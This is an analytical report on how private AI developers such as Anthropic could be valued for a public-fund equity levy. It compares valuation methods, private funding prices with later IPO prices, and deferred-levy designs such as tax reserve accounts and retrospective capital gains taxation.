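In *Anthropic*, an analysis for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) calculated the free cash flow needed to support Anthropic's $965 billion headline valuation. With a required return of 12% and growth of 3%, Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030. Putting $133 billion into the formula, with n at four years, gives a valuation of about $967 billion. At a required return of 10%, the same forecast would give $1.34 trillion.

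The forecast is even less certain. Rolfes set out three scenarios for Anthropic's revenue and profit margins. The company was worth $180 billion to $290 billion in the pessimistic scenario, $550 billion to $875 billion in the middle one, and $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion in the optimistic one. The highest figure is about nine times the lowest. Competent appraisers hired by a tax authority and a company could therefore disagree by hundreds of billions of dollars.

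New results can also overturn a forecast within months. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). An appraiser would have to decide whether that spending was temporary or a normal cost of running an AI developer.

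This kind of forecast usually values the business without the cash it already holds, so the appraiser must add the cash and subtract the debts to find what the shares are worth. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, about 14% of its headline valuation in May. The result is a value for all the shares together, which the appraiser still has to divide among the share classes.

Comparison with listed companies is quicker. An appraiser divides a listed company's value by its revenue, then multiplies the unlisted company's revenue by the result, known as the multiple. Finding a similar enough company is difficult. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) calculates that SpaceX went public at 94.5 times its revenue for the previous year, although much of its business is rockets and satellites. Anthropic's May round valued it at 20.5 times its annualised revenue. If the example company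 had $5 billion in revenue, it would be valued at $473 billion using SpaceX's multiple and $103 billion using Anthropic's.

Those two multiples also use different measures of revenue. SpaceX's uses revenue from a full past year, while Anthropic's uses a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which makes a fast-growing company look cheaper. Rolfes estimates that Anthropic's multiple would have been 22 to 28 if based on its likely 2026 revenue under normal accounting rules.

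Sales through partners can also distort valuations based on revenue multiples. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Rolfes, Anthropic counts the full amount customers pay, including the partner's share. A competitor that counted only what it kept would report less revenue from the same sales, so applying the same multiple to both companies would undervalue the competitor.

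Listed prices are also volatile. AllMind records that the chipmaker Cerebras closed at $184.52 on 2 September 2026 and $210.05 two days later. An appraisal based on Cerebras would have risen by 14% in that time, so the law should use average prices over several weeks. The method can't value a research company with no revenue, because any multiple of zero is zero. Rolfes lists Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion with annual revenue of zero.

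### Staff share sales and secondary trades

In a tender offer, a company arranges for investors to buy shares from its staff. Shareholders can also sell to other investors in a secondary trade. Either type of sale can provide a price for common stock, which a funding round does not.

A tender offer is the better evidence if many employees take part and buyers have seen the company's accounts. But employees may accept a low price because they need cash and have no other way to sell, while a buyer may overpay to gain a relationship with the company. A transaction's label is also an unreliable guide to its purpose. The payments company Stripe, for example, held a $6.5 billion funding round but said it did not need the money and was raising it so that employees could cash out and pay their tax bills (Fortune, 2026).

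Secondary trades are often smaller than funding rounds, and the few buyers who can take part may be unusually keen. Some companies barely allow such trades. Before Anthropic's IPO, Forge Global, a marketplace for private shares, warned customers that Anthropic did not permit direct transfers of its shares. Where a company restricts trading, high prices in a few sales may mainly reflect the scarcity of shares.

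Marketplaces may also compare the prices of different types of share. In their working paper, Gornall and Strebulaev describe an offer of common stock in Wish, an online shop, at $49 a share. The seller advertised this as a 20.6% discount to the price recent investors had paid, but did not clearly explain that those investors had bought preferred stock. The discount did not necessarily make the common stock a bargain, because if someone bought Wish for $750 million, the preferred investors would get all their money back and the common stockholders would get nothing.

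For a levy, these prices are best used to check the option method. If the method valued the example company's common stock at $63 and a large tender offer had just closed at $80, the tax authority should find out why the prices differ. The buyers might expect an early IPO, which would justify a price near $80, or they might have received something besides the stock for their money.

### The appraisals companies already have

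Most American start-ups already pay for regular valuations of their common stock. Section 409A of the US tax code penalises employees who receive options to buy stock for less than it was worth on the day of the grant. To avoid this, companies commission an independent appraisal at least once a year. If they follow the rules, the tax authority can reject the appraisal only by showing that it was grossly unreasonable.

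A levy could use these appraisals cheaply, but companies want them to be low because a low value lets employees buy stock for less. Nobody at the company benefits from a high value for this purpose. Gornall and Strebulaev write that accuracy is a low priority and that appraisers commonly choose assumptions that reduce the value. Square's appraisals used volatilities of 44% to 47%, about half the two professors' figure.

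The professors cite a sample report from eShares, an appraisal provider, in which investors at the median company in its third main funding round paid 186% more for preferred stock than the common stock was worth. That premium would put the example company's common stock at $35 a share and the whole company at about $61 billion, compared with $63 a share and $78 billion under the option method.

If the law set the levy as a fixed dollar amount and converted it into shares at the latest 409A appraisal, a low appraisal would make staff options cheaper but give the fund a larger stake. That tradeoff would discourage very low appraisals. But if the law used the same appraisal to decide a size exemption or calculate a cash payment, owners would have two reasons to keep it low, because it would make options cheaper and could reduce or eliminate the levy.

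### Discounts for shares that cannot be sold

Appraisers often reduce the value of unlisted stock because its owner cannot readily sell it. This marketability discount is easy to justify but hard to measure. The right discount may also differ between owners of identical shares, since an employee with a mortgage needs cash sooner than a public fund that plans to hold its shares for 20 years.

One way to estimate the discount is to price a put option, the right to sell a share at today's price on a later date. With 60% volatility and 4% interest, the option would cost 16% of the share's price for six months, 21% for one year and 32% for three years. These figures are probably too high, because the put protects its owner from any fall in price and still lets them benefit from a rise, while an owner of listed shares can only choose when to sell.

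An appraiser must also avoid applying the discount twice. The investors who paid $100 for the example company's preferred stock knew that they could not readily sell it, so their price already reflects this, as does the $78 billion that the option method derives from that price. A further 20% cut would be justified only if common stock were much harder to sell than preferred. Some discount is reasonable in a valuation based on listed companies, because it starts from shares that anyone can sell.

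If a company is allowed to pay in cash, a further 20% discount would cut the bill for its 5% stake from $3.9 billion to $3.1 billion. Saving $800 million would give its owners good reason to find an appraiser who supported the discount. The law should therefore either set the discount or prohibit it for valuations that start from a private price.

### Investors who are also suppliers

A funding round is useful evidence of a company's value only if investors wanted the shares and nothing else. AI developers raise much of their money from the companies that sell them chips and computing capacity. Anthropic's February 2026 round, at a headline valuation of $380 billion, included some of the $15 billion that Nvidia and Microsoft had promised to invest. According to Fortune (2026), that promise was part of a deal that would eventually commit Anthropic to buying about $30 billion of computing capacity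 from Microsoft.

Suppose a chipmaker buys 100 million shares in the example company for $10 billion, and the company agrees to buy chips from it. If the agreement earns the chipmaker $2 billion in extra profit, the chipmaker has in effect paid $8 billion, or $80 a share, and the headline price of $100 is too high. But if the chipmaker also sells the chips for $2 billion less than other customers would pay, the discount cancels out the extra profit and the headline price is about right. An appraiser cannot tell which happened without reading the supply contract.

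These relationships can dominate a company's accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (the direct cost of providing its services) went to Microsoft, a large shareholder. A change in Microsoft's prices would therefore change the profits in any forecast of OpenAI's cash flow. Suppliers may also be a source of revenue. Rolfes estimates that Amazon and Google could account for 15% to 30% of Anthropic's revenue, and notes that if either scaled back its commitment, Anthropic could lose sales and a major investor at once.

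The best check on a private valuation is the price paid by investors who do no other business with the company. Investment firms led Anthropic's $65 billion round in May, and AllMind reports that earlier commitments from large cloud companies supplied $15 billion of it. Most of the money came from elsewhere at the same price, so supplier deals probably did not determine the $965 billion valuation. Bot Mutiny, citing Quartz, reports that suppliers including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom also agreed to buy $26 billion of stock alongside the IPO. They would pay the IPO price, which public investors helped to set, so it is a more reliable guide to value than a price a supplier negotiates alone in a private round.

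### Money that arrives in stages

Announcements of AI investments often include money that the company may never receive. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and to provide up to $20 billion more later. According to AllMind, which quotes Amazon's accounts, none of the $20 billion was available at first, and it would become available as Amazon delivered agreed amounts of computing capacity. By the end of June, Amazon had invested $5 billion of the $20 billion in the May round.

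An appraiser should count only the cash the company has received. If an investor promises the example company $10 billion but pays only $2 billion now, adding the full $10 billion would overstate the company's value by $8 billion.

The price can also be misleading if the investor can choose whether to pay the rest. Suppose the investor buys 20 million shares at $100 now and may buy 80 million more at $100 in a year. It will buy them if the shares rise to $150, making $4 billion, and can refuse if they fall to $50. The first $2 billion pays for both the 20 million shares and this option. Assuming 60% volatility, 4% interest and equal rights for all shares, $2 billion is a fair price for the two together if each share is worth about $68. Multiplying the total number of shares by $100 would then overstate the company's value by almost half.

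This problem does not arise if the investor must pay the rest whatever happens, or if a new price applies to each payment. A levy law that relies on funding rounds should therefore use the price of an ordinary purchase where there is one, and require an appraiser to value any staged deal as a package.

### Prices that are out of date

AI developers can become much more valuable between funding rounds. Anthropic's headline valuation was $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. A public fund with 5% of the company would have recorded its stake at $19 billion the day before the May round and $48 billion the day after. Most of that rise must have happened gradually, but the fund would have had no new price to show it.

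Private investors face the same problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon increased the recorded value of its Anthropic preferred stock by about $50.5 billion because Anthropic's latest funding round had provided new prices. Amazon's accounts met the rules both before and after the increase, but they were a poor guide to what the stock was worth shortly before the round.

An appraiser could scale the last round's valuation by the company's revenue growth since then, but the result may be too high. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May. If its valuation had risen at the same rate, it would have reached $1.28 trillion in May, about a third more than the actual valuation. Investors valued the company at 27 times revenue in February but only about 20 times in May. Even so, this estimate would have been closer to the May valuation than February's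 figure, which was 61% too low.

### Safeguards

No method is reliable enough for a law to use alone. A sensible rule would start with the latest large funding round in which most of the money came from investors who did no other business with the company. An appraiser would then use the option method to adjust for different share classes, and compare the result with valuations based on a cash flow forecast and on listed companies. If the valuations differed greatly, the appraiser would have to explain which deserved more weight.

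The company should not choose the appraiser, because appraisers who want repeat business have reason to please their clients. The tax authority could instead draw three appraisers from an approved list and use the median of their valuations. One extreme valuation would then have no more effect than a moderately high or low one. The appraisers would need the same full investment contracts as the tax authority, as well as the supply contracts.

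If the two sides still disagreed, the law could have each propose a value and require an arbitrator to choose one of the two. If the company proposed $200 billion and the tax authority $75 billion, an arbitrator who thought the company was worth about $80 billion would choose the authority's figure. Each side would therefore have reason to propose a realistic value. This works badly when neither side knows much about what the company is worth, which may be the case here, given Rolfes' range of $180 billion to $1.65 trillion.

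If the company could pay cash instead of giving up shares, it could name the sum and let the fund choose between the two. If the company offered $3 billion for a stake worth $3.9 billion, the fund would take the stake. To choose well, the fund would need good information and managers who could resist pressure to take quick cash for citizens' payouts.

Averaging valuations reduces the effect of a single unusual price, but it also gives weight to outdated prices. The average of Anthropic's February and May valuations is $673 billion, which was far too low by the end of May. An average may be acceptable for yearly payouts because it stops them from rising and falling sharply. If the levy is a fixed dollar amount, however, a low average would give the fund too many shares, so the law should use the most recent reliable valuation.

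Adjusting the fund's stake could correct valuation mistakes discovered after the levy. Suppose the example company pays a $5 billion levy at its $100 billion headline valuation, which treats all shares as equal. The fund receives 52.6 million shares, or 5%. A year later, the tax authority discovers that a secret supply deal had inflated the price, and that the company was worth only $80 billion on the day of the levy. The fund should have received 6.25%, so the company issues it another 14 million shares. If the valuation had been too low, the fund would return some of its shares.

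The correction must rely only on facts that existed on the day of the levy. If the company was correctly valued at $100 billion then and doubled in value over the next year, the fund's shares would have doubled too, and neither side would owe the other anything. An IPO price a few months later can help reveal an error, but appraisers would have to separate the original mistake from later changes in the company's value. A deadline of two or three years would give the tax authority time to find hidden contracts without leaving investors permanently unsure how much of the company they own.

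## How private prices compared with market prices

The large AI companies that listed in 2026 all did so above their last private price, so a cash levy set at a fixed sum before listing would have collected too little. WeWork and Klarna, two older companies outside AI, listed below earlier private valuations, so a levy based on those valuations could have collected too much.

The best comparison uses the price of a single share, adjusted for any split, because a company's total value also includes newly raised cash.

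### Anthropic's funding rounds

Forge's *Anthropic stock* lists the price per share in each round. Anthropic later split its Class A and Class N stock ten for one, according to a Chinese market report, 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). The table therefore divides the earlier prices by ten. The last column shows what the shares taken by a 5% levy after each round would be worth at the $83 IPO price if the fund had kept them all and received no matching shares.

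| Funding round | Price per share | Headline valuation | 5% levy in money | Same levy in shares, at IPO price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $5.61 | $61.5bn | $3.1bn | $46bn |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | $183bn | $9.2bn | $54bn |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | $380bn | $19bn | $61bn |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | $965bn | $48bn | $68bn |

Later rounds would have diluted the March 2025 stake to about 3% of the company by the IPO, but the stake would have been worth 15 times the original sum. If Anthropic had paid the May levy in cash, the payment would have fallen $20 billion short, even though the levy was fixed less than six months before the IPO.

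A single round can also contain several prices. According to Forge, Anthropic issued about 101 million preferred shares at $589.01 each in May, before the split, along with 71 million at $50.48 and 93 million at $20.93. The cheaper shares probably went to holders of older convertibles whose terms had fixed a low price. Dividing the $65 billion total by all the shares gives an average of $246, which would value Anthropic at about $400 billion instead of $965 billion. A law that relies on the latest round should therefore specify the price investors paid in new cash.

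### Anthropic's IPO and first two weeks of trading

The IPO price of $83 was 41% above the May price. Anthropic and some existing shareholders initially sold 980 million shares, and the banks running the sale then used an option to buy 147 million more. Anthropic puts the final proceeds at $93.5 billion, of which existing shareholders received about $1.9 billion. The suppliers separately bought an additional 313 million Class N shares for $26 billion.

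Anthropic's headline valuation rose 55%, from $965 billion to about $1.5 trillion, while its share price rose by a smaller percentage. About $395 billion of the increase came from the higher price of shares that the May valuation already included. The other $140 billion or so came from additional shares, most of which Anthropic sold for cash.

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). They fell as low as $73.85 the next week, then recovered to close at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a news summary that draws on CNBC. In early December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported a close of $119.68, about twice the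 May price.

A public fund that had taken 5% of Anthropic in shares in May would have seen its stake change as follows:

| Date | Share price | Value of the fund's stake |
|---|---|---|
| May funding round | $58.90 | $48bn |
| IPO | $83.00 | $68bn |
| First day's close | $97.17 | $80bn |
| Low in late November | $73.85 | $60bn |
| Early December | $119.68 | $98bn |

New investors had paid for some of the shares included in the $1.5 trillion IPO valuation, and they would have diluted the fund's stake from 5% to about 4.6%. The stake would therefore have been worth less than $75 billion, which is 5% of that valuation.

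If the law had fixed the bill at $48 billion in May and Anthropic had paid in cash, the existing owners would have kept all the later gains. By early December the fund would have had about $50 billion less than if it had taken shares. Paying the same bill in shares at the IPO price would have given the fund 3.2% of the listed company. Paying in shares at the May price would have avoided the problem, because the same valuation would have set both the bill and the number of shares.

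### SpaceX and the Hong Kong listings

When SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. In June the combined company sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each (Holloway 2026, *SpaceX Share Price Crash Erases IPO Gains Within Days of Nasdaq Debut*). The IPO valued it at $1.75 trillion, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*. Excluding the $75 billion raised in the IPO, that is about a third more than the combined $1.25 trillion valuation at the merger. The rise per share would be smaller if SpaceX issued other shares in between.

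The February figure is weaker evidence of value than Anthropic's May price, because Elon Musk controlled both companies in the merger and no new investor paid cash for shares. The IPO can't show whether $250 billion was a fair price for xAI either, because the market has only priced it together with the rocket and satellite businesses. xAI could have lost half its value while the rest of the group gained more than that amount.

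SpaceX shares first fell below the IPO price on 15 July, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026). By 27 November they were at $127.44, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). That was 6% below the IPO price but roughly a quarter above the merger value.

The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong a day apart in January 2026. Investors had valued them at about $3.4 billion and $4.2 billion in their last private rounds. At their IPO prices, they were worth about $6.6 billion and $6.5 billion, including roughly $600 million of new money in each case. Excluding that money, Zhipu's value had risen by about 75% and MiniMax's by about 40%.

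Zhipu rose another 13% on its first day of trading, and MiniMax more than doubled on its own. A levy of 5% on MiniMax's last private valuation would have raised $210 million if taken in cash. If taken in shares, it would have been worth about $600 million by the end of MiniMax's first day of trading.

### Klarna and WeWork

Investors valued the Swedish payments company Klarna at $45.6 billion in June 2021 and at only $6.7 billion in July 2022. It listed in New York in September 2025 at $15.1 billion. Compared with the IPO price, the 2022 price looks too low and the 2021 price about three times too high. A 5% levy set as a dollar amount in 2021 would have cost the company nearly $2.3 billion, while a 5% stake taken then would have been worth at most about $750 million at the IPO.

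The office-rental company WeWork lost value faster. Its largest investor, SoftBank, paid $110 a share in January 2019, which gave WeWork a headline valuation of $47 billion. WeWork published its accounts that August, and investors objected to its heavy losses and its founder's power over the company. It withdrew its IPO in September, and in October SoftBank offered existing shareholders $19.19 a share as part of a rescue. A 5% levy in January would have raised $2.35 billion if collected in cash, but if collected in shares, it would have been worth about $410 million nine months later.

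| Company | Private price | Listing price | Change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $58.90 a share, May 2026 | $83 a share, November 2026 | +41% | $119.68 in early December |
| SpaceX with xAI | $1.25tn, February 2026 | $1.75tn, June 2026 | About +34% | 6% below IPO price in late November |
| Zhipu | $3.4bn, 2025 | $6.6bn, January 2026 | About +75% | Up 13% on first day |
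| MiniMax | $4.2bn, 2025 | $6.5bn, January 2026 | About +40% | More than doubled on first day |
| Klarna, from last round | $6.7bn, July 2022 | $15.1bn, September 2025 | +125% | Up 15% on first day |
| Klarna, from peak | $45.6bn, June 2021 | $15.1bn, September 2025 | −67% | Up 15% on first day |
| WeWork | $110 a share, January 2019 | IPO withdrawn; $19.19 a share in rescue | −83% | Listed through a merger in 2021; bankrupt in 2023 |

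The changes for SpaceX, Zhipu and MiniMax exclude the new money raised in their IPOs. Klarna's figures compare total valuations, which is less exact than comparing share prices.

### Pricing errors and real changes in value

A private price can differ from a later market price because private investors misjudged the company's value or because that value changed in the meantime.

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose 72%, from $47 billion in May to about $81 billion on 31 October, according to Dina. The share price rose by only 41% between the May round and the IPO, so investors paid less for each dollar of revenue in November than in May. If they had paid the same per dollar, the IPO price would have been about $101. On this evidence, revenue growth could explain the whole increase in the share price, and the May price could even have been too high.

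But the price the May investors paid already reflected the fast growth they expected. Only growth beyond that should have raised the price, and outsiders don't know exactly how much growth the investors expected. The May investors also bought preferred stock, whose extra rights can make a headline valuation too high, whereas the public bought common stock. The 41% therefore can't be divided neatly into error and real change.

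The difference between the IPO price and the first day's close is easier to interpret, because Anthropic barely changed overnight. Its shares closed 17% above the IPO price, a difference of about $12 billion on the fund's stake, even though the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% that day. Part of this gain was probably deliberate, because banks often price an IPO low to attract buyers. Dina quotes an IPO analyst, Jeff Zell, who said that asking for less than expected lets investors bid the price up.

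The banks had Anthropic's accounts, orders from many investors and weeks to gauge demand, but the valuation they suggested to investors fell from nearly $2 trillion to $1.4 trillion over about six weeks. A price from one private negotiation is unlikely to be more precise than the banks' valuations.

WeWork is closer to a pure pricing error. Its business changed much less in nine months than its price did, and the price collapsed after outsiders could read its accounts. Klarna's fall was more mixed, because interest rates rose sharply between its 2021 and 2022 rounds and listed payments companies also lost much of their value. A 2021 valuation based on listed companies would also have been far too high by 2022 unless someone had updated it.

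### Why successful listings are weak evidence

Companies usually choose to list when business is good and investors are keen. A struggling company may wait, sell itself cheaply or close. A study of only the companies that completed an IPO in 2019 would have left out WeWork.

Suppose investors value ten AI developers at $100 billion each. A year later, four are worth $150 billion and six are worth $40 billion. The average is $84 billion, so the investors paid too much overall. But if only the four successful developers list, every IPO is priced 50% above the last private price, and private valuations appear too low.

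The four AI listings in the table also all took place in the same year, during the same boom. If investors are too optimistic about AI, the private and public prices could both be too high. A fall in AI shares would then affect all four companies at once, so their listings provide less evidence than four unrelated successes would.

If companies can choose to pay a levy in shares or cash, a public fund could still lose money even when overestimates and underestimates of their value cancel out. Suppose investors value two companies at $100 billion each, but insiders know that one is worth $150 billion and the other $50 billion. A 5% levy in shares gives the fund stakes worth $7.5 billion and $2.5 billion, or $10 billion in all. If each company may pay $5 billion in cash instead, the stronger one pays cash and the weaker one hands over shares. The fund then gets $7.5 billion, a quarter less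 than if both had paid in shares.

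## How a levy deferred to a listing would work

A deferred levy fixes the public fund's claim now and collects it at a later liquidity event, such as an IPO or a sale, when owners can turn their shares into cash. Until then, the fund holds the company's promise instead of shares. The company might promise a sum of money with interest, a percentage of its eventual value, or new shares on terms set in advance. These promises can be worth very different amounts by the time the company lists.

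Suppose the example company, with its headline valuation of $100 billion, faces a 5% levy and lists three years later. Before listing, it sells new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged company, so earlier shareholders keep four-fifths of their previous percentages. The table shows what the fund would get from a successful listing and a poor one. Both listing values exclude money raised in the IPO, and all preferred stock has converted to common.

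| | Company lists at $300bn | Company lists at $40bn |
|---|---|---|
| Fund takes 5% in shares now | $12bn (4%) | $1.6bn (4%) |
| Fund takes 5% at the listing | $15bn (5%) | $2bn (5%) |
| Company owes $5bn at 5% yearly interest | $5.8bn (1.9%) | $5.8bn (14.5%) |

A fund that takes shares now carries the same risks as any other shareholder, including dilution. If it instead takes 5% at the listing, it still gains and loses with the company, but funding rounds before then don't shrink its stake. The company would have 1.25 billion shares by the listing and would issue another 65.8 million to the fund. As with S. 4825's free matching shares, the cost would fall mainly on the earlier owners. To avoid this, a legislature could promise the fund 52.6 million shares, adjusted for any split, instead of a percentage.

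The debt puts nearly all the risk on private owners. They keep almost all of the gain if the company does well, but give up about a seventh of it if the company lists at $40 billion. The fund's main risk is that the company fails and can't pay.

### A debt with interest

The debt starts at 5% of the company's value, which an appraiser estimates on the day of the levy. Interest accumulates each year, and the company pays at the listing, in cash or in shares at the listing price. The fund knows in advance roughly what it will receive. But the debt depends on a valuation made while the company is unlisted, and it isn't adjusted if the listing price implies a different value. The debt would start at $5 billion using the headline valuation, and at $3.9 billion using the option method's estimate of $78 billion.

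Interest also gives a successful company a reason to wait. In the $300 billion case, the price of a share rises from $100 to $240 before the fund receives anything, a return of 34% a year. If the company kept the $5 billion in its business and earned that return, it would have $12 billion after three years. It would pay the fund $5.8 billion and its owners would keep the rest.

Galle, Gamage and Shanske (2023), in *Solving the Valuation Challenge*, find that many deferred taxes likewise encourage people to delay whatever would make the tax due. Chicago, for example, lets some homeowners put off property tax until they sell, which encourages them not to sell. Charging interest helps only if the rate is at least as high as the return the owner expects. The richest taxpayers gain most from waiting, because they got rich partly through unusually good investments.

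A higher interest rate would not solve this for a levy. At 34% a year, the debt would grow to $12 billion. That is fair in the good case, but it would take 30% of a company that listed at $40 billion.

### A percentage of the eventual value

Galle and colleagues propose an unliquidated tax reserve account, or ULTRA, for taxing very rich people whose assets are hard to value. If the tax rate is 10%, the government receives a claim to 10% of the asset's value instead of a cash payment, and it collects when the owner sells. As with any percentage levy, nobody has to value the asset when the tax is imposed.

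The professors describe the claim as a notional equity interest. It pays like shares, but the government gets no votes and none of the legal protections that minority shareholders usually have. Under a levy on the example company, the fund would hold a contract entitling it to 5% of whatever shareholders eventually receive. The company would issue no stock until the listing.

This removes the financial reward for delay. If the company keeps money it would otherwise have paid in tax and invests it well, the government's claim grows at the same rate. In effect, the government charges interest at the company's own rate of return, which is 34% a year in the example's good case. In the $40 billion case, the share price falls from $100 to $32 and the interest rate is negative, so the fund loses money along with the shareholders.

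A company could still have a political reason to wait. Galle and colleagues note that sophisticated taxpayers may defer a tax in the hope that a later government will change it. A percentage claim does not remove that hope, and a fund that did not yet own shares would be easier to abolish than one that did.

### California's deferral accounts

Californians voted on a version of the reserve account in November 2026. Proposition 40, which a health workers' union official filed as *The 2026 Billionaire Tax Act* (Jimenez, 2025), would have charged residents worth more than $1 billion a one-time tax of 5% of their wealth. It would have taxed people rather than companies, so a founder of the example company would have owed the tax and the company would have issued no shares.

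Founders could have opened an "optional deferral account", which the text defines as an unliquidated tax reserve account, only if their tax bill exceeded the value of all their publicly traded assets. Whenever they withdrew money from the deferred assets or sold them, the state would have collected 5% of the amount. A founder who sold $1 billion of stock would have paid $50 million, even if the shares had doubled in value since 2026.

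The account was a contract with the state. It continued if the founder left California, and if the founder died, the estate had to settle it. A listing alone did not clearly end the deferral, so a founder who kept the shares after an IPO might have paid nothing for decades. An equity levy meant to collect money at the listing would need to make the listing trigger payment.

Other billionaires could have spread the tax over five equal yearly payments, with a charge of 7.5% a year on the unpaid balance. For a founder who owned 10% of the example company and owed $500 million, the charges would have added about $75 million.

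Those who did not defer needed a value for their private businesses, and the measure supplied a formula:

presumed value = (book value + 7.5 × average yearly profit) × percentage owned

Book value is a company's assets minus its debts, as recorded in its accounts. The measure averaged profits over up to three years and treated an average loss as zero. If the example company had a book value of $20 billion and made losses, the formula would value it at $20 billion. With average profits of $2 billion, the figure would be $35 billion.

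For AI developers, a second rule would usually have mattered more. It set a company's minimum value at the highest valuation in any funding round or other sale of equity in the previous two years, unless the owner had "clear and convincing evidence" that this would significantly overstate the company's value. That would have put the example company back at $100 billion. The minimum could also have stayed at an old peak after a company's value collapsed. At the end of 2022, Klarna's owners would have started from the $45.6 billion valuation of June 2021, although investors had since valued the company at $6.7 billion.

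Voting power could also raise the tax. The measure presumed that an owner's percentage of a company was at least as large as their percentage of the votes. A founder with 10% of the example company's shares and 30% of its votes would have faced a presumed tax of $1.5 billion instead of $500 million. The founder could have challenged this with strong evidence and a certified appraisal. The rule was meant to stop owners from hiding wealth behind complicated share classes, but it is poorly suited to AI developers that deliberately separate voting control from financial ownership, as Anthropic does.

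California voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, and the union behind the measure plans to try again in 2028. That will be harder because voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (ABC News, 2026) explains that only another ballot measure can undo the ban. Proposition 42 does not bind Congress, so it would not stop a federal levy. But the defeat of Proposition 40 cancelled what would have been the first large test of whether a tax authority can run deferral accounts for founders of private companies.

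### Working the tax out backwards

Most countries tax a gain only when the owner sells, so an owner who waits earns a return on the unpaid tax. The owner may therefore keep an asset even when a better investment is available, a problem called lock-in. To solve it, economists have looked for a way to charge tax at a sale without knowing what the asset was worth in earlier years.

One solution is to charge interest on the delayed tax, but the right amount depends on when the gain occurred, which cannot be worked out from the final price alone. An owner who held an asset for ten years has put off the tax for nine years if the whole gain came in the first year, but has not put it off at all if the gain came in the tenth.

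Senator Ron Wyden's proposed tax on billionaires deals with this by assuming that the gain accumulated evenly. The U.S. Senate's *Billionaires Income Tax Act* (2025) would tax rich people every year on the rise in value of assets that trade easily. For other assets, including most stakes in unlisted companies, they would wait until a sale and then pay the usual tax plus a "deferral recapture amount". The bill calculates that charge in four steps:

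1. Divide the gain equally among all the days the owner held the asset.
2. Calculate the tax that would have been due on each earlier year's portion.
3. Add interest from the date each year's tax would have been due until the sale, at the federal short-term rate plus one percentage point.
4. Cap the charge so that it and the ordinary income or capital gains tax together take no more than 49% of the gain.

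Suppose a founder makes $9 billion on shares held for three years. The bill assigns $3 billion of the gain to each year. At a 20% rate, the tax is $600 million a year, or $1.8 billion in all. If each year's tax is due at the end of that year, the first payment is two years late and the second is one year late. At 5% interest, the deferral charge is about $92 million. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Fetterman (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, this approach removes the need to value such assets every year.

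The even spread is only a guess, however. If the founder's shares had gained the whole $9 billion in the first year, the correct interest would be about $185 million. The founder would pay half of that, and waiting longer would move still more of the gain, on paper, into later years. Auerbach (1988), in *Retrospective Capital Gains Taxation*, pointed out that spreading gains smoothly would leave some lock-in for assets that rose early. Shares in AI developers that have multiplied in value within a few months are a good example.

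Auerbach's own tax, which he published in its final form in 1991, ignores both the original price and the actual path of the gain. It treats the owner as if the asset had grown from the start at the safe rate of interest, the return on an investment with no risk. For an asset that pays nothing until its sale, the formula is:

tax = A × (1 − e^(−t × i × s))

The tax is calculated as if the asset had grown at the safe interest rate, i, for the s years the owner held it, reaching the sale price, A. If the owner had paid tax on that growth every year at rate t, the investment would have grown more slowly and reached only A × e^(−t × i × s). The tax due is the difference between A and that amount.

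With a 20% tax rate and 4% interest, the tax is 2.4% of the sale price after three years and 7.7% after ten. A founder who sold a stake for $10 billion after three years would owe about $237 million. For an investor who expects no more than the market's normal return for the risk, the percentage rises over time by just enough to cancel the benefit of paying later. Auerbach proves that no other formula using only the tax rate, interest rate, sale price and holding period can cancel that benefit.

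But two people who each sell for $10 billion after three years would owe the same tax even if one had paid $1 billion and the other $20 billion. Auerbach acknowledges that taxing winners and losers at the same rate could be a political problem. *Retrospective Capital Gains Taxation in the Real World* (2009) confirms that the tax matches a yearly tax on gains when an investor is deciding what to buy, but not after the result is known. People with huge gains pay a lower effective rate than under the yearly tax, and people with huge losses pay a higher one. Galle and colleagues add that an owner who expects to beat the market would still gain by delaying. Their percentage claim removes that advantage.

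Auerbach's tax falls on each year's income, so its percentage rises with time. An equity levy is a single charge on ownership, so its percentage stays the same when the charge is worked out backwards from the listing price. Suppose the example company's shares are worth $240 each at listing, before it issues any to the fund. Discounting at 4% a year for three years gives an assumed price of $213 on the day of the levy. A 5% levy on the original 1 billion shares would then be $10.7 billion. Three years' interest at 4% brings it back to $12 billion, which is the value at listing of the shares the fund could have taken at the start.

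The discount and the interest cancel because they use the same rate, so a legislature could skip the calculation and promise the fund the original number of shares. It should not treat the $213 as evidence of what the company was worth three years earlier, when investors paid $100.

### Warrants and convertibles

A warrant would let the fund buy new shares at the listing for a price fixed on the day of the levy. Suppose the fund can buy 52.6 million shares at $100 each. If the company lists at $300 billion, the fund makes about $7.1 billion, and the company can hand over shares worth that amount so the fund needs no cash. If the company lists at $40 billion, each share is worth about $32, so the warrant is worthless.

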